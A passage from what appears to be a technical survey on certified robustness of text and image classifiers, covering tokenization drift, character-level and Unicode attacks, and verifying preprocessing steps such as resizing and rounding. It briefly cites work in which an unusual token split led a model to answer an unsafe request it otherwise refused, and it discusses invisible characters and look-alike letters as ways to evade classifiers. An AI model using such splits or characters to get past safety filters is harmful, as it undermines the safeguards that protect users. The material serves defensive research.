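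They also split tokens deliberately to see how sensitive training is. Splitting about one token in 25 changed a training update 0.556 times as much as replacing the whole batch of responses. That rate is 50 times the highest one they observed, so this does not show that ordinary drift does comparable damage. They also ran 18 pairs of longer training runs, in which one run used the original tokens and the other had a tenth of them split. The run on the original tokens finished ahead 14 times. Its average advantage was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8.

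Agents that call tools have further sources of drift that change the text itself. LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026) describes a model that writes a tool call without spaces. The software parses the call into a data structure and later writes it out again with a space after every comma and colon. Some templates also delete the model's earlier reasoning when a new user message arrives. Reapplying a chat template changed the text in four of six cases that Dong and Qin constructed, and rebuilding a tool call changed it in all nine of the cases they constructed for that step.

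Decoding can also alter text. A Transformers *fix* to the Llama 3 converter turned off a clean-up step, inherited from BERT, that silently removed spaces before full stops and exclamation marks. A companion *fix* skips this step for all BPE tokenizers.

The usual remedy is to store the original token numbers instead of rebuilding them from text. vLLM, a program for serving language models, can return them with each response, and the training systems *ProRL Agent* (2026) and *Polar* (2026) keep them throughout. New messages still need a template, and adding a message must not change the earlier tokens. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) tested this for tool results with 19 templates, and 18 passed. Qwen3's template failed because it inserts an empty reasoning block only in the model's latest turn and drops it when a tool result follows, but changing one line fixed this.

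Drift can affect a chat system because the model's own replies become part of its next input. If an auditor rebuilds that input from a saved transcript and certifies the result, the certificate may apply to a different token sequence from the one the model received. Drift cannot affect a classifier that reads only what users type, because the encoder produces all of its tokens.

### How models handle unusual splits

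A model often gives the same answer when the same text is split into tokens differently. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks, splitting the questions into tokens in unusual ways. The table shows the average share of the models' original performance that they kept.

| Model | Random finer split | One token per character |
|---|---|---|
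| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Some splits even improved performance. Grouping digits in threes from the right, as people do when writing large numbers, raised Llama's accuracy on ten-digit arithmetic from 36.5% to 70.2%. Models without instruction tuning handled non-canonical splits badly and often continued character-level text with misspelled nonsense. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports that robustness also depends on the language.

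These averages do not replace a certificate. With random token splits, even Qwen lost 16.8 percentage points on one benchmark of ambiguous pronouns. Dong and Qin also cite work by Geh and colleagues in which a model refused an unsafe request under the normal split but answered it under an unusual one.

### Why token numbers have no useful distance

For images, a team can subtract the distance between the two preprocessed tensors from the certified radius. This does not work directly for token numbers, because they are arbitrary labels. The correct and faulty encodings of 'The' also have different lengths, so a team cannot subtract one from the other. Comparing them position by position also fails, because one extra start marker can make almost every position differ.

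Edit distance between token sequences satisfies the triangle inequality. If a certificate covered every sequence within r token edits of P(x), and P′(x) were d edits away, the certificate would still cover every sequence within r − d edits of P′(x). But d is often large. It is 1 for a duplicated start marker, 6 for the typo in "station", and 11 for the outdated Mistral Nemo tokenizer on one short string, and it can be 176 when the 600-token text is truncated on the other side.

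The network looks up a vector for each token, but measuring distance between these vectors does not avoid the problem. A pixel can change by one grey level, but a token can only be replaced, which also replaces its vector with another token's. A certificate for small changes to the vectors may therefore not cover even one replacement.

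## What text certificates say about changed characters

Some text certificates cover word replacements, others cover small changes to token embeddings, and a few cover character edits. Typing errors change characters, so a certificate for words or embeddings helps against them only if someone knows how changing one character affects the words or embeddings.

### Replaced words

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) starts from a list of permitted substitutes for each word. It finds the smallest box containing the vectors of the word and its substitutes, then propagates the box through the network as intervals. If "great" has the vector (0.8, 0.1) and "good" has (0.6, 0.3), the box runs from 0.6 to 0.8 and from 0.1 to 0.3. A 20-word sentence with five substitutes per word has 6²⁰ variants, almost four quadrillion, and one calculation covers them all. The certificate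 has no radius, so an attacker may replace every word, but only with its listed substitutes.

The intervals widen with every layer. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) found them too loose to use for BERT. Randomized smoothing scales better because it treats the network as a black box. SAFER, a smoothing method from 2020, swaps words for random synonyms and takes the most common prediction. The 2022 paper, which proposes a rival method, reports that SAFER gained some robustness only when its ordinary accuracy fell from 96% to 82%. The paper's own method certified 76.45% of IMDB film reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews against word substitutions.

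RanMASK replaces random words with a mask symbol, so its radius is measured in replaced words, whatever the replacements are. *CluCERT* (2025), a method for large language models, replaces randomly chosen words with similar ones.

*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) points out that inserting a single word voids any certificate that covers only substitutions. Its method deletes each word with probability p and takes a vote over a classifier's predictions on what remains. It extends RS-Del, a 2023 method for two-class problems that had been used only for malware detection.

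Suppose an attacker inserts, deletes or substitutes r words in total. With probability at least pʳ, the random deletions remove every word involved, and what remains then looks the same for both texts. Each label's share of the vote can therefore change by at most 1 − pʳ. The top label is safe if its lead over the runner-up, pA − pB, is at least twice that amount, which gives the radius

r = ⌊log(1 − (pA − pB)/2) / log p⌋,

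where the brackets mean rounding down. With p = 0.9, pA = 0.95 and pB = 0.05, the radius is 5 words. Even a unanimous vote gives only 6, so the deletion rate sets a ceiling. Against an attacker who can only insert words, the same vote gives a radius of 21.

| Dataset | Words per text | Deletion rate | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with smoothing | Median radius | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
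| AG-News (news topics) | 38 | 80% | 94.84% | 93.33% | 2 | 3 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 231 | 90% | 93.47% | 88.26% | 2 | 6 |
| Spam-assassin (spam) | 228 | 90% | 98.02% | 97.81% | 6 | 6 |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 | 90% | 99.16% | 98.28% | 6 | 6 |
| SatNews (unreliable news) | 385 | 95% | 94.22% | 92.07% | 8 | 13 |

At least half the spam and LUN texts reach the maximum certifiable radius. Film reviews do worse, perhaps because a single word such as "not" can reverse their meaning. Huang and colleagues certified at 95% confidence, so each text has up to a 5% chance of an invalid radius, compared with 0.1% in Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet experiments.

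They also examined TextCRS, which is claimed to cover limited insertions, deletions and substitutions. Its radius is zero for any text of more than two words when converted to edit distance. *AdaptDel* (2025) extends deletion smoothing by making the deletion rate adaptable. It counts edits in the units the chosen tokenizer produces, so its radius is hard to interpret unless the tokenizer is named.

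### Moved vectors

Other certificates place a norm ball around the network's input vectors. *NLP verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) lists several such methods for recurrent networks and transformers. The ball may not cover even one replaced token, and it contains no sequence with a different number of tokens.

*Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) trains language models against small vector perturbations and plots where real edits land. Most word edits stay inside the region around the clean sentence that the training covers, but many character edits fall outside it because they break a token into pieces. Changing a letter's case usually keeps the token whole. To handle broken tokens, the method also searches the single-character variants of a sentence for the worst one and trains on it. The training doesn't prove robustness, so it produces no certified radius.

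### Edited characters

*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) certifies networks that read characters directly. It computes interval bounds over a simplex, a shape whose corners are the vectors of the permitted variants and which also contains every mixture of them. The character variants replace letters with neighbouring ones on the keyboard. With one substitution, a sentence has at most 206 variants in SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, and 722 in AG-News.

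*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) allows any character to be changed, inserted or deleted, which raises the number of variants to as many as 33,742 and 85,686. Interval bounds on the input fail here because they need a fixed length, and because a box that allows any character at any position contains every sentence of that length.

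Their method, LipsLev, bounds the Lipschitz constant with respect to edit distance in characters. Inserting or deleting a character adds or removes one vector, and a substitution moves one vector to another. One edit therefore changes the input by at most M, the larger of the longest character vector and the greatest distance between two character vectors. Each convolutional layer can enlarge the change by at most a known factor, and so can the final comparison of two labels. Multiplying M by these factors gives a constant G for each rival label, and the certified radius is

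r = ⌊(score of the top label − score of the rival) / G⌋,

taken for the rival that gives the smallest result. Training keeps G at or below 1, so a lead of 2.7 guarantees at least two character edits.

The table shows the percentage of texts that the networks classified correctly, with and without edits. The exhaustive check ran the network on every variant with one edit.

| Dataset | No edits | One edit, exhaustive | One edit, intervals | One edit, LipsLev | Two edits, LipsLev | Two edits, under attack |
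|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 74.80 | 62.07 | 29.10 | 38.80 | 13.93 | 46.47 |
| SST-2 | 69.69 | 45.22 | 19.00 | 18.69 | 1.83 | 26.11 |
| Fake-News | 98.00 | 92.00 | 91.33 | 91.33 | 75.33 | 79.33 |
| IMDB | 69.57 | 61.00 | 47.30 | 28.73 | 6.80 | 52.20 |

LipsLev takes about 0.01 seconds per AG-News text, versus 29 seconds for the exhaustive check, but it certifies much less robustness than the models actually have. For two edits, the true figure lies between the last two columns. The Fake-News results come from only 50 articles.

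The constraints reduce accuracy substantially. On SST-2 validation sentences, networks with ordinary training reached 86–89% accuracy, but none of their predictions were certified. The constrained networks reached 63–67%, and always giving the same answer would score 55.7%. Longer texts were easier to certify, which Abad Rocamora and colleagues attribute to one character having less effect on the meaning of a long text. The networks also add up evidence over all positions, so a long text can give the predicted class a larger lead.

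Modern text classifiers use tokenizers and transformers, which LipsLev does not cover. Abad Rocamora and colleagues list the Lipschitz constant of a tokenizer as one of the things still missing.

### One typo, one look-alike letter and one invisible character

The six merge rules from the previous section turn the word "station" into a single token. The Cyrillic letter а looks like a Latin a but takes two bytes in UTF-8. A zero-width space is invisible and takes three bytes. The tokenizer has no merge rules for these bytes, so it returns each byte as a separate token.

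| Edit to "station" | Resulting tokens | Edit distance in characters | Edit distance in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last letter becomes m | st, a, t, i, o, m | 1 | 6 |
| Latin a becomes Cyrillic а | st, two single bytes, tion | 1 | 4 |
| Zero-width space after "sta" | st, a, three single bytes, tion | 1 | 6 |

A certificate for substituted tokens covers none of these edits, however large its radius, because every new sequence is longer than the original. Certificates based on synonym lists don't cover them either, since a list for "station" might contain "stop" and "terminal" but not "statiom". A tokenizer that replaces unfamiliar words with one "unknown" token would keep the sequence the same length, but that token is not on the list either.

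The next table shows which certificates cover each edit if their radius is at least 1.

| Certificate | Typo | Look-alike letter | Invisible character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals over synonyms | No | No | No |
| Norm ball around token vectors | No | No | No |
| RanMASK, words split at spaces | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CERT-ED, words split at spaces | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keyboard substitutions | Yes, m is next to n | No | No |
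| LipsLev | Yes | Only if in its alphabet | Only if in its alphabet |

The two word-smoothing methods handle changed characters surprisingly well. They split the text at spaces before the model's tokenizer runs, so a word with altered characters still counts as one word. Inserting a zero-width space into a word doesn't split it if the splitter follows the Unicode standard, which does not class that character as white space. However, RanMASK's certificate fails when an edit adds or removes an ordinary space, because that changes the number of words.

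LipsLev's alphabet contains the characters that occur in the dataset. A character outside it has no vector, so the proof covers a text containing such a character only if the software first removes the character or maps it to one in the alphabet.

### From a character budget to a token budget

Let T(k) be the largest edit distance in tokens that k character edits can cause. A certificate for any R token edits covers k character edits if

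T(k) ≤ R.

By the triangle inequality, T(k) is at most k·T(1), so a bound for one edit is enough to start with.

For some merge tables, T(1) is infinite. Nidhögg gives an example with these rules, in order of priority:

a + a, a + b, a + ab, b + aab, aab + b, aa + b.

The tokenizer splits "aabbaabbaabb" into three aabb tokens. Adding one b at the front changes the tokens to baab, baab, baab, b. With n repetitions of aabb, the edit distance between the token sequences is n + 1, so no fixed token budget covers a one-character insertion in every text. This happens because the last rule creates aab, which higher-priority rules use. Nidhögg also gives a polynomial-time method for deciding whether the distance is bounded for a given table.

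T(1) is always finite for tables like GPT-2's, in which every rule that creates a token comes before the rules that use it. Among six-rule tables with this ordering, the largest T(1) is between 12 and 28.

Suppose a team applies deletion smoothing to tokens instead of words. With 90% of the tokens deleted, the radius is at most 6, which covers the typo in "station" but not a second typo anywhere in the text. At 95% deletion, the maximum radius is 13, enough for two such typos. To cover the general bound of 28 for a single edit, the software would have to delete about 97.6% of the tokens and classify a 500-token text from about 12 of them. For GPT-2's table, the bound is over a billion, so a useful radius is unattainable.

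Details of the actual text can tighten the limit on how many tokens a one-character edit changes. If the splitting stage confines the edit to one piece of L bytes, the new piece has at most L + 4 bytes, because a UTF-8 character takes at most four. Neither version of the piece can have more tokens than bytes, so the edit changes at most L + 4 tokens. For a 12-letter English word, the limit is 16 tokens, which is still more than the smoothing ceilings above.

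A team can also run the tokenizer on every single-character variant of a sentence and record the largest distance from the original tokens. This gives the exact worst case for one edit to that sentence, and it takes little time compared with running a network. With two edits, the longest SST-2 sentences have about a billion variants to check.

Typical edits change far fewer tokens than the worst case. *Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text* (2024) put different prefixes before a fixed sentence and found that only the prefix's SentencePiece tokens changed. Berglund and van der Merwe likewise expected long chains of changes to be uncommon in realistic text. These observations help estimate speed or average accuracy, but a certificate has to hold for whichever edit an attacker picks.

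Even a small token distance can reduce a model's accuracy. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of models with different tokenizers, found that typos and scanning errors, such as 0 for O, tend to harm models with whole-word tokens more, because one changed character splits a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026), Steger, Li and colleagues split words in unusual ways without changing any characters, and the accuracy of a Llama model with about a billion parameters fell by 29.8%. Fine-tuning on randomly split words kept accuracy almost constant, even with three extra splits per original token. This training could also make a smoothed vote more decisive and so enlarge a certified radius, but the paper did not test that.

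### Certifying the string itself

The proof of deletion smoothing assumes nothing about the classifier whose predictions are put to a vote, so that classifier can include the tokenizer. If the software deletes characters from the string before running the tokenizer and the network, the radius is measured in character edits and T(k) is not needed.

The difficulty is that certification requires deleting much of the text. A unanimous vote gives a radius of r only if the deletion probability p is at least 2^(−1/r), so certifying one edit requires deleting at least half the characters, and certifying six requires deleting about 89%. A film review may still be recognizable as positive from 23 of its 231 words, but it is much harder to recognize from a tenth of its letters, because individual letters, unlike words, have almost no meaning.

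Deleting whole words is a good compromise. One character edit changes at most two words, because it can join two words or split one. A radius of 6 words therefore protects against any three character edits, or any six that don't affect spaces. The median film review has a radius of 2 words, so it is safe against any single character edit. Each character edit counts as at most 2 word changes, compared with at least 6 token changes in the "station" example.

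Exhaustive checking also avoids the translation. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used it as a baseline, and it works for any classifier, including one with a tokenizer, because it runs the classifier on every variant. This may be practical before deployment for one edit to a short sentence, but only if the alphabet is small. Unicode has more than 150,000 characters, so a 100-character sentence has over 30 million single-character variants unless the system restricts its input.

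### Unicode and input cleaning

*Bad Characters* (2022), by Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, tested language systems of the time against invisible characters, look-alike letters, and control characters that reorder or delete text on the screen. One such change could significantly reduce the performance of vulnerable models, and three were enough to break most of them. The attacks also worked on commercial systems from Microsoft and Google.

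Edit distance poorly predicts what a reader will notice. An attacker can insert a hundred zero-width spaces into a message without changing how it looks, and that many edits exceeds every certified radius in this section. If the software deletes every zero-width space before tokenization, the altered message produces the same tokens as the original, and the inclusion condition holds at distance zero. The certificate then has to cover only the edits that this cleaning does not remove.

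No single cleaning step removes every problem. NFKC normalization, for example, keeps the zero-width space. It also keeps Cyrillic а, because Unicode treats it as a different letter from Latin a. Replacing look-alikes requires a separate table of confusable characters.

Normalization can also enlarge an edit. NFKC expands one Arabic ligature, U+FDFA, into 18 characters, including three spaces. If a certificate counts characters after normalization, inserting this ligature counts as 18 insertions toward its limit. Inserting it in the middle of a word also turns that word into four after normalization. The factor of 2 for word smoothing therefore holds only if the software splits the text into words before normalizing them.

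Cleaning also damages legitimate text. Removing zero-width characters breaks Persian words that use the zero-width non-joiner to keep certain letters apart, and it splits the many emoji that consist of several symbols linked by a zero-width joiner. Removing accents makes the French words "pêche" (fishing or peach) and "péché" (sin) identical. A table that replaces Cyrillic look-alikes turns the Russian word "сор" (litter) into the English "cop".

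A less strict rule flags only words that mix alphabets. It catches "station" with one Cyrillic letter and leaves Russian text intact, but it misses words made entirely of look-alike letters and may flag legitimate product names.

### Verified regions around sentences

Casadio and colleagues, whose method produced the competition benchmark safeNLP, measured how many altered sentences fall inside the regions a verifier examines. They used medical queries and questions in which users ask whether they are talking to a robot. As in safeNLP, a small classifier labelled vectors from Sentence-BERT.

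They compared cubes of a fixed size around each sentence with boxes drawn around several altered versions of it. These versions had changed words for the robot questions and were rewritten by Polyjuice, a language model, for the medical queries. The test sentences also included misspellings. They used the verifier ERAN, which relies on bound propagation.

| Dataset | Region | Regions verified | Altered sentences inside any region |
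|---|---|---|---|
| Robot questions | Cube, half-width 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% |
| Robot questions | Cube, half-width 0.05 | 0.00% | 38.47% |
| Robot questions | Box around altered versions | 1.80% | 47.67% |
| Medical queries | Cube, half-width 0.005 | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Medical queries | Cube, half-width 0.05 | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Medical queries | Box around altered versions | 50.09% | 28.74% |

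The small cubes are easy to verify but contain almost no altered sentences. For the medical queries, they contained just 10 of 11,209. A team that reported only the 97.86% figure would seriously mislead readers about its protection against rewording.

The boxes score better on both measures than cubes of half-width 0.05. However, the last column includes sentences in regions the verifier could not prove, and those sentences have no guarantee. Marabou, a complete verifier, raised the share of verified boxes to 11.69% for robot questions and 61.57% for medical queries. Adversarial training inside such boxes raised these shares to 45.12% and 82.24%.

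In a later experiment, Casadio and colleagues counted only verified boxes. These contained 21.65% of 44,013 altered robot questions and 70.6% of 15,530 altered medical queries, including paraphrases by the language model Vicuna. Both totals match the number of altered sentences the team had generated before filtering them and building the boxes, so most of the test sentences probably helped to define the boxes. That would explain why the percentages are close to the shares of boxes verified, 21.89% and 73.47%. The share of new paraphrases inside a verified box could be much lower. Replacing Sentence-BERT with a larger, 2.7-billion-parameter embedding model reduced the shares of altered sentences inside verified boxes to 13.52% and 25.48%.

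A verified box can also contain a sentence whose correct label differs from the box's. This happened in at most 3 of the 3,400 boxes for robot questions and in none for medical queries. One example was "You a chump", an altered version of "Are you a chump?". Vicuna's paraphrases were less reliable. Two people judged that 70–88% of a sample kept the original label, and they often disagreed about which ones.

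Casadio and colleagues drew a box around the Sentence-BERT vectors of each sentence and five randomly misspelled versions of it. For classifiers trained without adversarial training, Marabou verified 4.88% of these boxes for robot questions and 64.03% for medical queries. A verified box guarantees the label for the five misspellings used to build it. It covers another misspelling only if Sentence-BERT also places that one inside the box, and the proof does not limit how far one changed character can move the vector.

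## Putting preprocessing inside the verified network

The safeNLP proofs leave out the tokenizer and Sentence-BERT, and most image proofs leave out decoding and resizing. Where preprocessing consists of ordinary arithmetic, a team can close this gap by making it the first part of the network. The verifier then examines the combined function

h(x) = f(P(x))

and proves that h gives label c for every raw input x in S. If production runs the same h, the inclusion condition needs no separate check, because the proof already starts from what the system receives. If production runs f behind separate resize code, P and P′ can differ as before. The team therefore has to ship h as one unit.

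How much of P can go into the proof depends on the step:

| Step | Form inside the network | Treatment in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization | Scaling and shifting each channel | Exact |
| Cropping, reordering channels | Selecting or moving values | Exact |
| Resizing at a fixed size | Multiplication by fixed weights | Exact up to the first nonlinear step |
| Clipping | A line with two bends | Approximate, or exact with case splits |
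| Rounding | A staircase | Approximate, with an error of half a level |
| JPEG decoding, tokenization | Branches and loops that depend on the data | Usually outside the proof |

### Merging normalization, and the padding trap

Suppose a neuron in the first layer computes Σ wᵢzᵢ + b, where zᵢ = (xᵢ − mᵢ)/sᵢ is a normalized value and xᵢ is the pixel on the 0–1 scale. Substituting the formula for zᵢ gives

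Σ (wᵢ/sᵢ)xᵢ + (b − Σ wᵢmᵢ/sᵢ).

For each input i, the merged layer divides the weight wᵢ by its channel's standard deviation sᵢ and subtracts wᵢmᵢ/sᵢ from the bias, where mᵢ is the channel's mean. With a red weight of 2 and a bias of 0.1, the merged weight is 2/0.229 = 8.73 and the merged bias is 0.1 − 2 × 0.485/0.229 = −4.14. A red pixel of 200, scaled to 200/255, gives 2.71 whether normalization is merged into the layer or done separately.

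Merging can introduce errors at the image border. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights over the image, and many networks surround the image with zeros so that the grid also fits at the border. In a normalized tensor, zero represents the mean colour, which for ImageNet is a grey of about (124, 116, 104), but after merging it represents black.

Take a single row of red values and a filter with three weights of 0.229 and no bias. At the left edge, the filter covers one padding value and two pixels, 0.8 and 0.6. The original network computes

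0.229 × (0 + 1.376 + 0.502) = 0.43.

The merged filter has weights of 1 and a bias of −3 × 0.485 = −1.455. If the padding is still zero, the result is 0 + 0.8 + 0.6 − 1.455 = −0.055, which a ReLU turns into 0. Padding with the mean, 0.485, restores the correct value of 0.43.

In a 224 by 224 picture with a 3 by 3 filter, only 892 of the 50,176 filter positions touch the padding, so an accuracy test might not reveal the mistake. The proof would still be about a different network, and later layers spread the error inwards.

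Padding functions often accept only one value for all channels, which makes it awkward to pad each of three channels with its own mean. It is simpler to subtract the mean in a separate layer and merge only the division, so that zero keeps its old meaning. A team can also leave the whole normalization as a separate layer. Batch normalization, a common network layer, has the same scale-and-shift form after training, and several benchmarks described by Ladner and colleagues contain it. The extra layer loses no precision in theory, but the ACAS Xu tests with the CAISAR platform showed that it can cause timeouts and expose software faults.

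### Resizing as a layer

At a fixed image size, resizing is two matrix multiplications, D = L·X·R. Area resizing by a whole-number ratio is average pooling, a standard layer. For antialiased kernels, an ordinary convolution matches the resize in the interior but not at the borders, where the resize function rescales its weights, while the matrices match it in both places.

Verifiers that carry linear functions or zonotopes through the network handle this layer exactly. A zonotope describes each value as a centre plus fixed multiples of shared noise terms that range between −1 and 1. Multiplying by a matrix changes the centres and the multiples but keeps the same noise terms, so the zonotope still captures how the values vary together. These verifiers lose precision only when a nonlinear step, such as a ReLU, forces them to approximate.

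A tool that first computes a separate range for each resized pixel loses this information. Let a, b and c be neighbouring source pixels that can each change by up to 8 grey levels. Suppose the resize produces two pixels,

y₁ = (a + b)/2 and y₂ = (b + c)/2,

and the next layer computes y₁ − y₂. The shared pixel b cancels, leaving (a − c)/2, which can change by at most 8. With separate ranges, y₁ and y₂ can each change by 8, so their difference appears to change by up to 16. That calculation allows b to rise in one pixel and fall in the other at the same time. If the difference is 12 in the original picture and must stay positive, the exact calculation gives a minimum of 4 and the proof succeeds. Separate ranges give −4, and the verifier returns "unknown".

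Giving each output value its own range loses no precision for an l∞ bound when the resize's output pixels share no source pixels, because the outputs can then change independently. Separate ranges are very loose for an l2 bound. When area resizing reduces an image from 896 to 224 pixels per side, an edit with l2 norm 2.0 changes the resized image by at most 0.5 in l2 norm. Any single output value can change by the full 0.5, so separate ranges allow all 150,528 values to change by 0.5 at once, which is an l2 distance of 194.

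Starting from the larger image also makes the query much larger. An 896 by 896 colour image has 2.4 million values, twice as many as the largest input that Ladner and colleagues list, and the phone photograph has 36 million. A zonotope needs a noise term for every source value that can change. For the 896 by 896 image, storing the resize as one dense matrix W would take 363 billion numbers, whereas L and R together contain only about 400,000. Methods that work backwards from the final scores suit this layer better, because they can bound the network first and apply the transposed matrices at the end.

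L and R depend on the size of the source image, so each size needs its own version of h and its own proof. This is manageable for one photograph, but a service that accepts every width and height from 224 to 4,000 pixels would need 14.3 million versions. The service could instead restrict uploads to a few sizes, or certify the resized picture and divide the radius by the resize gain. The gain is the product of a vertical and a horizontal factor, so 3,777 one-row calculations cover every size.

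### Clipping and rounding

Clipping to the range from 0 to 1 is easy to express with two ReLUs:

clip(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).

Clipping x to the range 0 to 1 can be written as ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), so a verifier for ReLU networks can handle it. One of the competition's traffic-sign detectors already contains a clipping layer. If x lies between 0.9 and 1.3, the clipped value lies between 0.9 and 1. Interval arithmetic on the formula gives a much wider range, 0.6 to 1.3, because it treats the two ReLUs as independent. A tool with its own rule for clipping can clip both ends of the range instead, which gives the exact range. Complete verifiers can also split the problem into cases where x is below, inside or above the valid range.

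Rounding is a staircase, flat almost everywhere with sudden jumps. For a single value, a verifier can round both ends of its interval, so 140.3 to 140.6 becomes 140 to 141. To preserve the relationships between pixels, it can use the bounds

x − 0.5 ≤ round(x) ≤ x + 0.5.

In the example with three source pixels, y₁ − y₂ is at least 4 before rounding. Rounding can lower y₁ by half a level and raise y₂ by half a level, so the difference is still at least 3 and the proof still holds. Over a 224 by 224 colour image, however, an error of half a level in every value gives an l2 distance of 0.76 when pixel values are scaled to between 0 and 1. Case splits could remove this uncertainty, but an image with many thousands of rounded values has far too many combinations to check.

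Some verification tools accept step functions. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, supports the floor function, which rounds down. A traffic-sign benchmark also includes step functions, in networks whose layers output only −1 or 1.

A team that expresses rounding as floor(x + 0.5) has to check how it handles exact halves. That formula rounds 140.5 up to 141, but the Round operation in ONNX, the file format that most verifiers read, rounds it to the nearest even number, 140. When area resizing averages 16 pixels, about one output in 16 is an exact half, and the two rules disagree on half of those. They therefore differ on about 4,700 values in a 224 by 224 colour image, an l2 distance of 0.27. If the team verified one rule and deployed the other, this difference would use up more than half of a radius of 0.5.

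Rounding also makes counterexamples harder to find. Several competition tools start with projected gradient descent, which follows the slope of the network's output towards a wrong answer. The slope of a rounding function is zero almost everywhere, so the search gets no direction unless the tool temporarily replaces the function with a straight line.

A genuine counterexample to the query may not be a possible image. Verifiers usually treat pixels as real numbers and may return a value such as 137.4, which an 8-bit file cannot store. The 2026 competition required counterexamples to satisfy the input limits exactly, with no tolerance, and recomputed the outputs with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime. A fractional pixel can pass both checks. The team should round such an image to whole grey levels and run h again. If the label is then correct, the claim about real files is still neither proved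 nor disproved.

### JPEG files and strings

Current verifiers are designed for a fixed sequence of operations on fixed-size arrays. JPEG's entropy decoding stage does not fit this form because it reads codes of different lengths one after another, so changing one bit can shift where every later code begins. A bound on the compressed file, such as "each byte changes by at most 1", therefore does not translate into a useful bound on the decoded pixels.

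The steps after entropy decoding are linear apart from some rounding and clipping, so a team could in principle put them into h and start the proof from the recovered coefficients. The proof would cover small changes to the coefficients, but not other edits to the file.

Verification usually starts from decoded pixels, with the decoder held fixed. If S is finite, a team can also enumerate it. One encoder with 100 quality settings produces at most 100 versions of a photograph, so running the full system on all of them settles the claim without a verifier. For a larger set, the team can verify h on a box that contains all the decoded pictures.

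Tokenization poses a similar problem, because one edit can change the number of tokens and a range of token IDs has no useful meaning. Exhaustive checking still works for short texts and one edit. The automaton that Berglund, Martens and van der Merwe built for byte-pair encoding is more compact, since it can represent the token sequences of a large set of strings without listing them. But competition queries describe inputs by constraints on the elements of a tensor. Using the automaton would still require splitting its output into cases of fixed length and finding a verifier for the language model. Deletion smoothing avoids both steps by voting on the output of the whole text pipeline.

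### What current tools accept

The tools in the 2026 competition differ widely in which operations they support. The table lists the features most relevant to preprocessing, as the tools' developers described them.

| Tool | Place in 2026 | Supported operations |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | General networks, including average pooling and trigonometric functions |
| PyRAT | 3 | Convolutional networks and transformers, with floor among the supported functions |
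| Bright | 7 | Only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLUs |
| nnenum | 11 | ReLU networks with any linear layer that ONNX Runtime supports |
| Agate | 13 | Most common ONNX operations, but no output shapes that depend on the input |

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) described nearly the same set of benchmark networks a year earlier. Neither report's overview lists resizing, image decoding or tokenization among the layers. Neither report measures how much time such steps would add or how much precision would be lost, so the effect of a verified resize on a large classifier is hard to predict.

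Benchmark designers have nevertheless put other ordinary calculations inside networks. A power-grid benchmark includes the equations that check whether a predicted solution is physically acceptable, because the query language then had no trigonometric functions. Another benchmark includes the dynamics of a controlled system. In a third, on database indexes, the original software used one network's prediction to choose a second network. Verifiers could not easily handle that switch, so the designers trained a single larger network instead. A proof about the larger network covers the deployed software only if that software runs the same network.

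Users can add missing operations to some tools. auto_LiRPA, the library behind α,β-CROWN, computes bounds for general PyTorch calculations. According to auto_LiRPA's *Custom Operators*, a user must define the operation, write a rule for its bounds and register its name. A mistake in that rule could invalidate the whole proof, so it is safer to write a resize as matrix multiplications, which already have rules. TorchLean's *CROWN Operator Index* lists ready-made rules for arithmetic, batch normalization, pooling and indexing, and optional ones for trigonometric functions.

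The verifier analyzes only the steps in the exported ONNX file. PyTorch's exporter records the tensor operations inside the model, so a normalization or resize layer in the model is included, while Pillow or OpenCV code in the loading script is not. An extension library for ONNX Runtime provides operations for decoding images and tokenizing text, but these are additions to the ONNX standard, and none of the tool descriptions in the 2026 competition mentions them.

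Putting the preprocessing and the network in one file does not remove all ambiguity. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that verifiers prove properties of the ONNX translation, not of the original network, and that ONNX has no formal definition of what its operations compute. Its documentation explains convolution in one sentence and refers readers to NumPy, PyTorch or TensorFlow for details of some other operations. In resizing, kernel width and pixel alignment can change a pixel value by tens of levels. Writing the resize as explicit matrices leaves much less room for interpretation.

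Deployment software also has limits. Qualcomm's *Supported ONNX Ops* includes Resize and Round, but the converter reads array shapes only once, when it prepares the model. A graph that computes its resize weights from each upload's size would therefore have to become a fixed-size graph, which verifiers also need.

### Rotations, shifts and zooms

Rotating, shifting or zooming a picture also uses interpolation. An ordinary resize applies fixed weights to varying pixels, whereas in a geometric certificate the picture is fixed and the weights vary with the angle or distance. For rotation, the verified function takes the angle as its input, calculates the rotated picture and classifies it, so S is a range of angles.

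A shift along one row is the simplest case. Suppose three neighbouring pixels are 10, 200 and 30, and the picture moves by a fraction t of a pixel. Bilinear interpolation gives

y₁ = 10 + 190t and y₂ = 200 − 170t.

For t between 0 and 0.1, y₁ ranges from 10 to 29 and y₂ from 183 to 200. Their sum is 210 + 20t, so it stays between 210 and 212. A box around the two pixels would allow any sum from 193 to 229, because it lets them vary independently even though a single movement causes both changes.

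Rotation is harder. For an output pixel at position (u, v) from the centre, the function reads the source at

(u cos θ − v sin θ, u sin θ + v cos θ).

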